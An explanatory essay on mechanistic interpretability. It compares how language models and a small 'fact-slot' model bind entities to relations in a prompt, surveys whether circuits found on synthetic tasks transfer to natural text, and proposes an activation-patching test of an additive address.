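The most distinctive feature of the fact slot's address is the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found a similar sum in language models. They tested 11 models with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on relations such as family ties and age order. A typical prompt stated that Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter, and the questions included relationships that the prompt only implied.

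In one experiment, researchers took a prompt about Alice, her daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol, and replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a prompt about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. If the activations at "Eve" had stored "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. The activations therefore contain a name and a role that applies in whichever prompt they are placed.

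To test whether the two simply add, Qin and colleagues wrote the activation of name $n$ in role $s$ as

$$a(n, s) \approx \phi(n) + \psi(s).$$

They recorded the activations for the same name in two roles and subtracted one from the other. The name cancels, leaving $\psi(s_2) - \psi(s_1)$. In a prompt with other names, they then added this difference to one person's activations and subtracted it from another's. In most of the models and tasks, the model answered as if the two people had swapped roles.

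The role isn't a token position. Putting Eve in place of the first "Beth" made her Carol's mother as well as Alice's daughter, even though the second clause still named Beth, and rearranging the model's position signals made little difference. Numbering each distinct person in order of first appearance would explain both results. The roles could therefore be related to the ordering IDs, although the two come from different tasks and nobody has compared the vectors directly.

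The models seem to first look up the role of the queried name, then find the role of the answer, and finally look up the name with that role. The first and last steps use different attention keys and values, so the experimenters could change one step without changing the other. After such an edit, the model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother.

### Comparing the circuits

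The table compares the fact-slot circuit with the two kinds of lookup in language models. The column on entities combines results from several models and tasks, so it doesn't describe a single circuit.

| Part | Fact-slot model | Language models, entities | Language models, labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model stores facts | Comma after each fact | Mostly the entities' own tokens | Label tokens |
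| Additivity | Entity + relation | Entity + tag (Feng and Steinhardt); name + role (Qin and colleagues) | Writers add a class direction to the label's vector |
| Matching | By content | By position, content and pointer (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | By content: the class of the sentence |
| Number of heads | 4 | 72 in Llama-7B (Prakash and colleagues) | In Qwen3-4B, about 20 writers, 90 readers and 24 brakes (Gao and Gao) |
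| Extra parts | None found | Heads that find and transmit a fact's number | Gate, brakes, and later heads and MLPs that help write the answer |

Interventions on both models support a separation between address and payload. In Qwen3-4B, changing the attention keys at a label token affects which label the readers select, and changing the values affects what they copy. In the fact-slot model, moving an address changes which comma the model reads, but the evidence for the payload is indirect because nobody patched it.

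Causal experiments also support matching by content in both language models and the fact-slot model. Patching "Ann" into the end of a prompt can make a language model retrieve what Ann loves in that prompt, and giving a distractor the queried address makes the fact-slot model return the distractor's value. The experiments are not exactly equivalent, because the first changed the query and the second changed a distractor's address.

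The evidence for additivity is stronger in the language models, where researchers added and subtracted tags and roles and the answers changed as predicted. In the fact-slot model, they showed only that a sum closely fits the addresses, and then moved only whole addresses. The terms of the sums also differ, since "Lives_in" means the same in every prompt, while a tag or a role gets its meaning from the other entities in the prompt. The models all combine two pieces of information by addition, which suits the way attention heads read and write, but this doesn't mean that they encode relations in the same way.

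The comma is only analogous to a label token. A comma has no useful content of its own, so attention heads must supply the whole fact. A label token already contains the content to be retrieved, so the heads need to add only an address, which is the information used to find it. That address is also much simpler than a comma's because it distinguishes two classes and several slots may share it, whereas only one fact in a prompt should match both Anna and "lives_in".

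Calling the two Layer 1 heads of the fact-slot model "readers" is also an analogy. They select and copy, as the readers in Qwen3-4B do, but they use a query that L0H0 prepared in the same form as the addresses. In Qwen3-4B, two other heads carry about 40% of the effect of changing the query's class, and the direction they write is nearly perpendicular to the one that marks the class in the slots, so the readers' weights have to translate between the two directions. An experimenter who searched Qwen3-4B for a query that resembled the stored address would probably miss it.

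## How can a finding be carried from a synthetic task to natural text?

*Investigating Relational Composition* names larger language models as the natural next step for the fact-slot work. That would mean giving up the format that made the circuit easy to trace, and anything the format left out could change the circuit.

### What the format leaves out

In the fact-slot prompts, every entity is a single token, but real names often take several, and different people can share parts of a name. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. The first two attention layers sum the name's tokens at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. The sum alone isn't enough because the sport depends on the full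 name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but someone named Michael Duncan may not.

An additive address has a similar weakness. If it gives both parts of a name equal weight, "Henry James" and "James Henry" get the same address. A language model may therefore have to recognise the person first and then build the address from the result, several layers later than the fact-slot model does.

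Paraphrase makes relations harder to match. "Anna lives in Paris" and "Anna's home is in Paris" state the same fact, so both phrases have to lead to the same relation vector, or the model will miss the second sentence when asked where Anna lives. Word order can also cause a problem. In "Paris is where Anna lives", the value comes before the name, so the activation at "Paris" can't contain the name because the model hasn't read it yet.

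Natural text also has no fixed marker after each fact. In "Anna, who works in Rome, lives in Paris", the first comma comes before any fact is complete. A model may still store facts at punctuation in some sentences. Nanda and colleagues compared Pythia's activations with and without the earlier text, and found that the difference in early layers was especially large at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". The activations at these tokens therefore contain information from further back, but that information does not necessarily include stored facts.

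According to *Slot Machines* (2026), language models can represent the current entity and the previous one at the same token, in largely perpendicular directions. But the models tested made only limited use of this representation of the previous entity. They usually attended instead to an earlier token where that entity was still the current one.

Knowledge stored in the weights also complicates the move to natural text. An arbitrary symbol means nothing outside its prompt, but a model already associates "Michael Jordan" with basketball. Nanda and colleagues cite a finding that the heads that extract an athlete's sport do so even when the prompt asks about something else. If a prompt claimed that Jordan plays golf, the stored answer would probably compete with the stated one. MLPs also matter, because they could let a model learn a lookup table of entity-relation pairs instead of a sum.

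Finally, the heads in a language model also perform functions that the synthetic task does not test. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) describes a head in Pythia 410M that attends mainly to the first token of the text but also behaves like an induction head. Removing only this head halved the model's accuracy on a synthetic induction test. A researcher who labelled the head by its main behaviour would have left it out of the induction circuit.

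### The case against toy tasks

Some critics, including Stephen Casper in an interview with Filan (2023), doubt that small invented tasks are worth the effort. They object that anyone who can solve a task with a short program already has a good hypothesis about what the network computes. In a language model, coming up with the hypothesis is the hard part, and toy tasks let researchers skip it. The analysis takes a lot of expert labour too, which may not be feasible for larger models. Filan and Casper also discuss how to tell whether interpretability is making progress, and a benchmark that tests whether tools can find "Trojan horses" hidden in a network.

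The fact-slot study is open to this objection because the researchers knew that the model had to match an entity and a relation, and earlier work on binding had suggested what to look for.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda and colleagues warn that toy models can be highly misleading, because what can be learned from them depends on how closely they resemble the real thing. The team also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers. These networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia, even though the team had complete control over the data. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and considered them a reason to move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

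That failure concerns memorisation, though. The researchers' explanation is that arbitrary facts have no structure for a network to exploit, so there may be nothing interpretable to find between the name and the sport. Retrieval from a prompt is a more promising subject because it follows a rule that works for any fact.

Researchers usually defend toy tasks as a source of hypotheses. Simplified problems have led to useful theories in many sciences, and ideas that fail on larger models can be discarded. The induction head supports this defence, since researchers found it in two-layer models and then looked for it in larger ones. But the defence holds only if someone tests the hypotheses on larger models, and there are several ways to do that.

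### Linking a task to performance on text

The easiest link to establish is between a model's score on the synthetic task and its score on natural text. In associative recall, a prompt such as "H 1 C 4 M 7 C" should continue with "4". This task shows how the link can fail and how researchers can repair it.

Several proposed replacements for attention, called gated convolutions, could solve associative recall perfectly. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and found that the gated-convolution models were up to 2.1 points worse than attention models in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. About 82% of the gap came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling something from earlier in the text. The synthetic task had missed this weakness because each sequence required only one recall, while ordinary text requires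 many, at varying distances. The revised task, multi-query associative recall, distinguished the two kinds of model and has since become a common test for alternatives to attention. Hybrid models that added attention only where the input required it closed 97.4% of the perplexity gap.

Each fact-slot prompt also contains only one question, so these prompts could hide a similar weakness. Even a close link between scores doesn't show which circuits the models use, because two models can recall equally well by different methods.

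### Removing the same heads on natural text

A more direct test is to find heads on synthetic prompts and then remove them while the model reads ordinary text. Xu did this with induction heads, using synthetic prompts of random tokens in which a pair A B occurred once and A appeared again at the end. Xu selected the heads whose attention to B was at least 50 times the uniform level, set their output to zero, and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

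In OLMoE 1B-7B, four of the 256 heads met this criterion. Removing them reduced accuracy on the synthetic prompts from 4.8% to zero, while removing random heads reduced it to 1.3%. On web text, at positions where the next token had already occurred, the four heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as random heads did, and the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. Xu concludes that the same circuit performs induction on real text.

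The evidence supports a weaker claim, that these heads matter more than their neighbours for predicting repeated tokens. The positions on web text include any word that has occurred before, even "the", which a model can often predict without induction. The intact model also failed on over 95% of the synthetic prompts. The comparison also depends on which random heads are removed. When Xu repeated the random removals with eight other seeds on a larger set of heads in Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model.

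Another of Xu's experiments shows that heads that perform a synthetic task may do little for natural text. A 51-million-parameter model was trained on children's stories mixed with retrieval prompts, in which it had to recall a secret code given earlier. Removing four heads from the first layer cut retrieval accuracy from 84% to 15%. The loss on ordinary text rose from 1.71 to 1.82, but removing four other heads from that layer raised it almost as much, to 1.80. The retrieval heads were therefore little more important for the stories than the other four, perhaps because children's stories rarely require recalling a code.

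### Comparing the heads that training changes

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, fine-tuned the attention heads of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on long documents, using either real data or synthetic data of varying realism, and tested each resulting model on the real version of the task. In one task, the model finds the paragraph that answers a question. In another, it uses three linked facts, and in the third, it identifies which documents support a statement.

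The most artificial data contained no natural language. For the task with three linked facts, it consisted of dictionaries with random four-character names and values, and questions whose answer was a property of a property of a property. This is three-step relational retrieval, with the dictionary as the entity and the property as the relation. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3-8B.

| Real task | No fine-tuning | Symbolic data | Best synthetic data | Real data |
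|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the answering paragraph | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Combine three facts | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Cite supporting documents | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Symbolic data helped on all three tasks, but never as much as real data. Making the synthetic data more realistic didn't always help. On the first task, fine-tuning on synthetic documents with real names and varied surrounding text gave 0.31, worse than no fine-tuning.

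Zhao and colleagues then compared the models' retrieval heads, which find the needed information in a long text and copy it. The retrieval heads of models trained on synthetic data largely overlapped with those of the model trained on real data. The more similar a model's retrieval heads were to the real-data model's, the better it tended to perform. But some models trained on synthetic data used mostly the right heads and still did worse. Patching the shared heads from a better model into a worse one improved the worse one, so the synthetic data had trained these heads less effectively.

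This is good evidence that symbolic and natural retrieval use the same heads within a language model. It is weaker evidence about models like the fact-slot model, because Llama and Mistral had already learned from natural text, and fine-tuning on symbols may only have strengthened heads that already existed.

### Adding one difficulty at a time

If natural text differs from a synthetic task in many ways at once, researchers can't tell which difference made a circuit fail to carry over. TinySQL, by Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), avoids this by changing the task in steps. A model reads a database description and an English request, then writes a command in SQL, a database language. The task has five levels of difficulty, from selecting a column to combining tables. Every level has a version with synonyms, in which a request may say "earnings" for a column named "salary". The first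 three levels also have a version that repeats the exact names, and the easiest has a third version with freer phrasing. Each of the nine datasets contains 100,000 examples.

Harrasse and colleagues replaced names in either the request or the database description and found that, in the exact-name version, a small model copied column names directly from the request and never looked them up in the description. Synonyms blocked this shortcut because the model had to match words with different spellings. They are also a simple example of the paraphrase that relational retrieval leaves out.

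The circuits became harder to isolate as the models grew. In a two-layer model with 33 million parameters, 14 attention heads recovered 85.4% of the accuracy on the easiest level. In models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, heads selected in the same way recovered only 5–10%, because many of the most important connections ran through MLPs. Keeping every head in 14 layers raised recovery to 71.6% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but a circuit that large explains little. The drop shows that a method that works on a two-layer model can fail on the same task in a larger one, but not that MLPs had taken over the heads' function, because the models differed in both depth and training.

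Generalized Associative Recall, a benchmark from Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), adds knowledge stored in the model's weights to the retrieval task. In ordinary associative recall, the key is the same as the query, and the answer is the same as the value. The benchmark replaces one or both of these "same" relations with others. For example, after "John has an apple. Mary has a dog", the model has to complete "So Mary has a kind of" with "animal". This requires retrieving "dog" from the prompt and using the fact, stored in the weights, that a dog is an animal.

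Ni and colleagues created 384 tasks by varying the relations, adding negation and asking for yes-or-no answers. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, averaged 71.5% accuracy but fell below 40% when both relations required outside knowledge and the sentence contained a negation. Newer models might do much better, but the steps in difficulty are still useful for comparing circuits.

Ni and colleagues traced the circuits for eight of the tasks in Vicuna-33B. In a task that asked for a category, certain late heads attended to "car" and produced "vehicle". These heads selected a fact, as Layer 1 does in the fact-slot model, but didn't copy the payload unchanged. The yes-or-no tasks used heads that signal whether a statement is true or false, and the fact-slot circuit has no equivalent heads. Researchers could see which of these parts appear, and when, by training the fact-slot model on prompts that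 replace one "same" relation at a time.

### Making a language model easier to trace

Researchers can also train a simplified model on natural language. Korznikov and colleagues object that toy tasks contain no natural language, so it is unclear whether results from them carry over. They therefore trained their sparse transformer, which has eight active neurons per MLP, on children's stories.

GPT-4o-mini described what activates a neuron, then used that description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model with a similar loss, compared with 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed MLPs eight times as wide to reach that loss.

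For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. When Korznikov and colleagues switched off all but eleven neurons, the model kept 95% of that probability. One of the eleven responds to hunger, and setting it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons also kept 95% of the original probability. The median circuit size was 12 neurons.

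But these circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain how attention moved the information about Jack's hunger to the end of the prompt. How that information moves is the main question in relational retrieval. A model of this kind would be more useful for testing what MLPs do with names and paraphrases before the heads retrieve a fact.

### One task can have several circuits

All these comparisons become harder if the language model has no single circuit for the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have one. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the rule for the answer. One task was entity binding, where the prompt describes objects in labelled boxes and the model must say what one of the boxes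 contains.

They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on the new variant less well than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. Of the 136 pairs of variants they compared across the three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

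A circuit can stop matching the model when the only change is which fact the prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first entity had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions, where 1 is a full match with the model, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth entity. The circuits for these two positions shared 41% of their combined connections, compared with 60–76% for neighbouring positions. This fits the earlier finding that language models mix several retrieval methods in proportions that depend on a fact's position.

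Mixing the variants in one dataset doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit that scores well on all of them may combine different mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with entity binding, the discovery method returned one circuit in Llama that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on binding. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on binding, so the mixed circuit evidently combined two mechanisms.

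A circuit found on one template is evidence only about that template until someone tests it on others. If the circuit doesn't transfer, the algorithm may still be the same, because different heads could be matching addresses and copying payloads. Similarly, the same roles can end up in different heads when a small model is trained more than once. To find out whether the algorithm carries over, researchers need to test its predictions in the new setting rather than look for the same heads.

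### A test for the additive address

The additive address is precise enough for such a test. Suppose a language model reads this prompt:

`Anna lives in Paris. Ben lives in Oslo. Anna works in Rome. Ben works in Lima. The city Anna lives in is`

The hypothesis is that the end of each fact holds an address of the form $\mu + u_e + v_r$ that the model uses to find the answer. The vector $u_{\text{Anna}}$ should be the same for "lives in" and "works in", regardless of whether Anna comes first or second.

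*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) gives a rival account, in which language models number the entities and relations in a text and bind each attribute to a pair of numbers, like a cell in a table. If Anna is the first entity and "lives in" is the first relation, Paris would be in the cell for entity 1 and relation 1. A linear probe can read these numbers from the activations, where they lie mainly along two directions, one for entities and one for relations. Finding two separable parts wouldn't distinguish the accounts, because both predict them. The accounts differ on whether the parts represent Anna and "lives in" themselves or the numbers assigned to them.

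Before testing the sum, the experimenter has to find the fact slots. They write a second prompt in which Ben lives in Paris and Anna lives in Oslo, with everything else unchanged. They then save its activations at the ends of the first two facts and patch them into the original prompt. This changes the name in each slot but keeps the city and the slot's place in the order. If the model now answers Oslo, it uses the names stored there.

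The experimenter should try both the city's last token and the full stop, in every layer. Blocking attention can narrow the search. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the queried entity's token in layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. These layers roughly matched those where the entity tokens held the binding information.

The next step tests the sum. Let $h(e, r)$ be the average activation at the slot for entity $e$ and relation $r$, over many prompts with different cities and the facts in random order. The experimenter calculates the difference between the two names using only facts about work:

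$$\delta = h(\text{Anna}, \text{works in}) - h(\text{Ben}, \text{works in}) \approx u_{\text{Anna}} - u_{\text{Ben}}.$$

They then add $\delta$ at the end of "Ben lives in Oslo" and subtract it at the end of "Anna lives in Paris". This resembles the swaps in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, but uses names instead of tags. If the address is additive, the model should answer that Anna lives in Oslo and Ben in Paris, and still answer that Anna works in Rome. If the model has a separate entry for each pair, a difference learned from "works in" should not carry over to "lives in".

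To test the rival account, the experimenter also calculates the average difference between the slots of the first and second people mentioned, across all names. Swapping this difference between the two slots should change the answer only if the model uses the order of mention. The order is random when calculating $\delta$, and the names are random when calculating the order difference, so neither difference should include the other.

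| Edit to the two "lives in" slots | Answer if the address contains names | Answer if it contains order numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names' difference | Oslo | Paris |
| Swap the order difference | Paris | Oslo |

A model that uses both would respond partly to each edit, and the proportions may depend on how many facts the prompt contains.

The result needs a scale. Let $p_{\text{sum}}$, $p_{\text{patch}}$ and $p_{\text{random}}$ be the shares of prompts in which the model answers Oslo after the $\delta$ edit, after the whole-slot patch and after adding a random vector as long as $\delta$. Then

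$$R = \frac{p_{\text{sum}} - p_{\text{random}}}{p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{random}}}$$

is the part of the patch's effect that the sum reproduces. If the shares are 81%, 90% and 1%, $R$ is about 0.9. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each share is at most 1.6 percentage points.

A high $p_{\text{patch}}$ with $R$ near zero would refute the additive address for these prompts, because the model would be using the names in the slots but not in a form that carries over between relations. The experimenter should choose the threshold in advance, for example 0.2. If the whole-slot patch has no effect in any layer or position, the slots probably don't contain a usable name, and the fact-slot account fails before the question of an additive address arises. The experimenter should first patch several consecutive layers at once, though, because later layers might reread the original name and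 undo the change.

The last step is to calculate $\delta$ on one template and apply it to templates with longer names, different wording, and questions about the first, middle and last facts. If $\delta$ succeeds on "works in" and "lives in" but not on "has a home in", the model has an additive address only for some ways of stating a fact.
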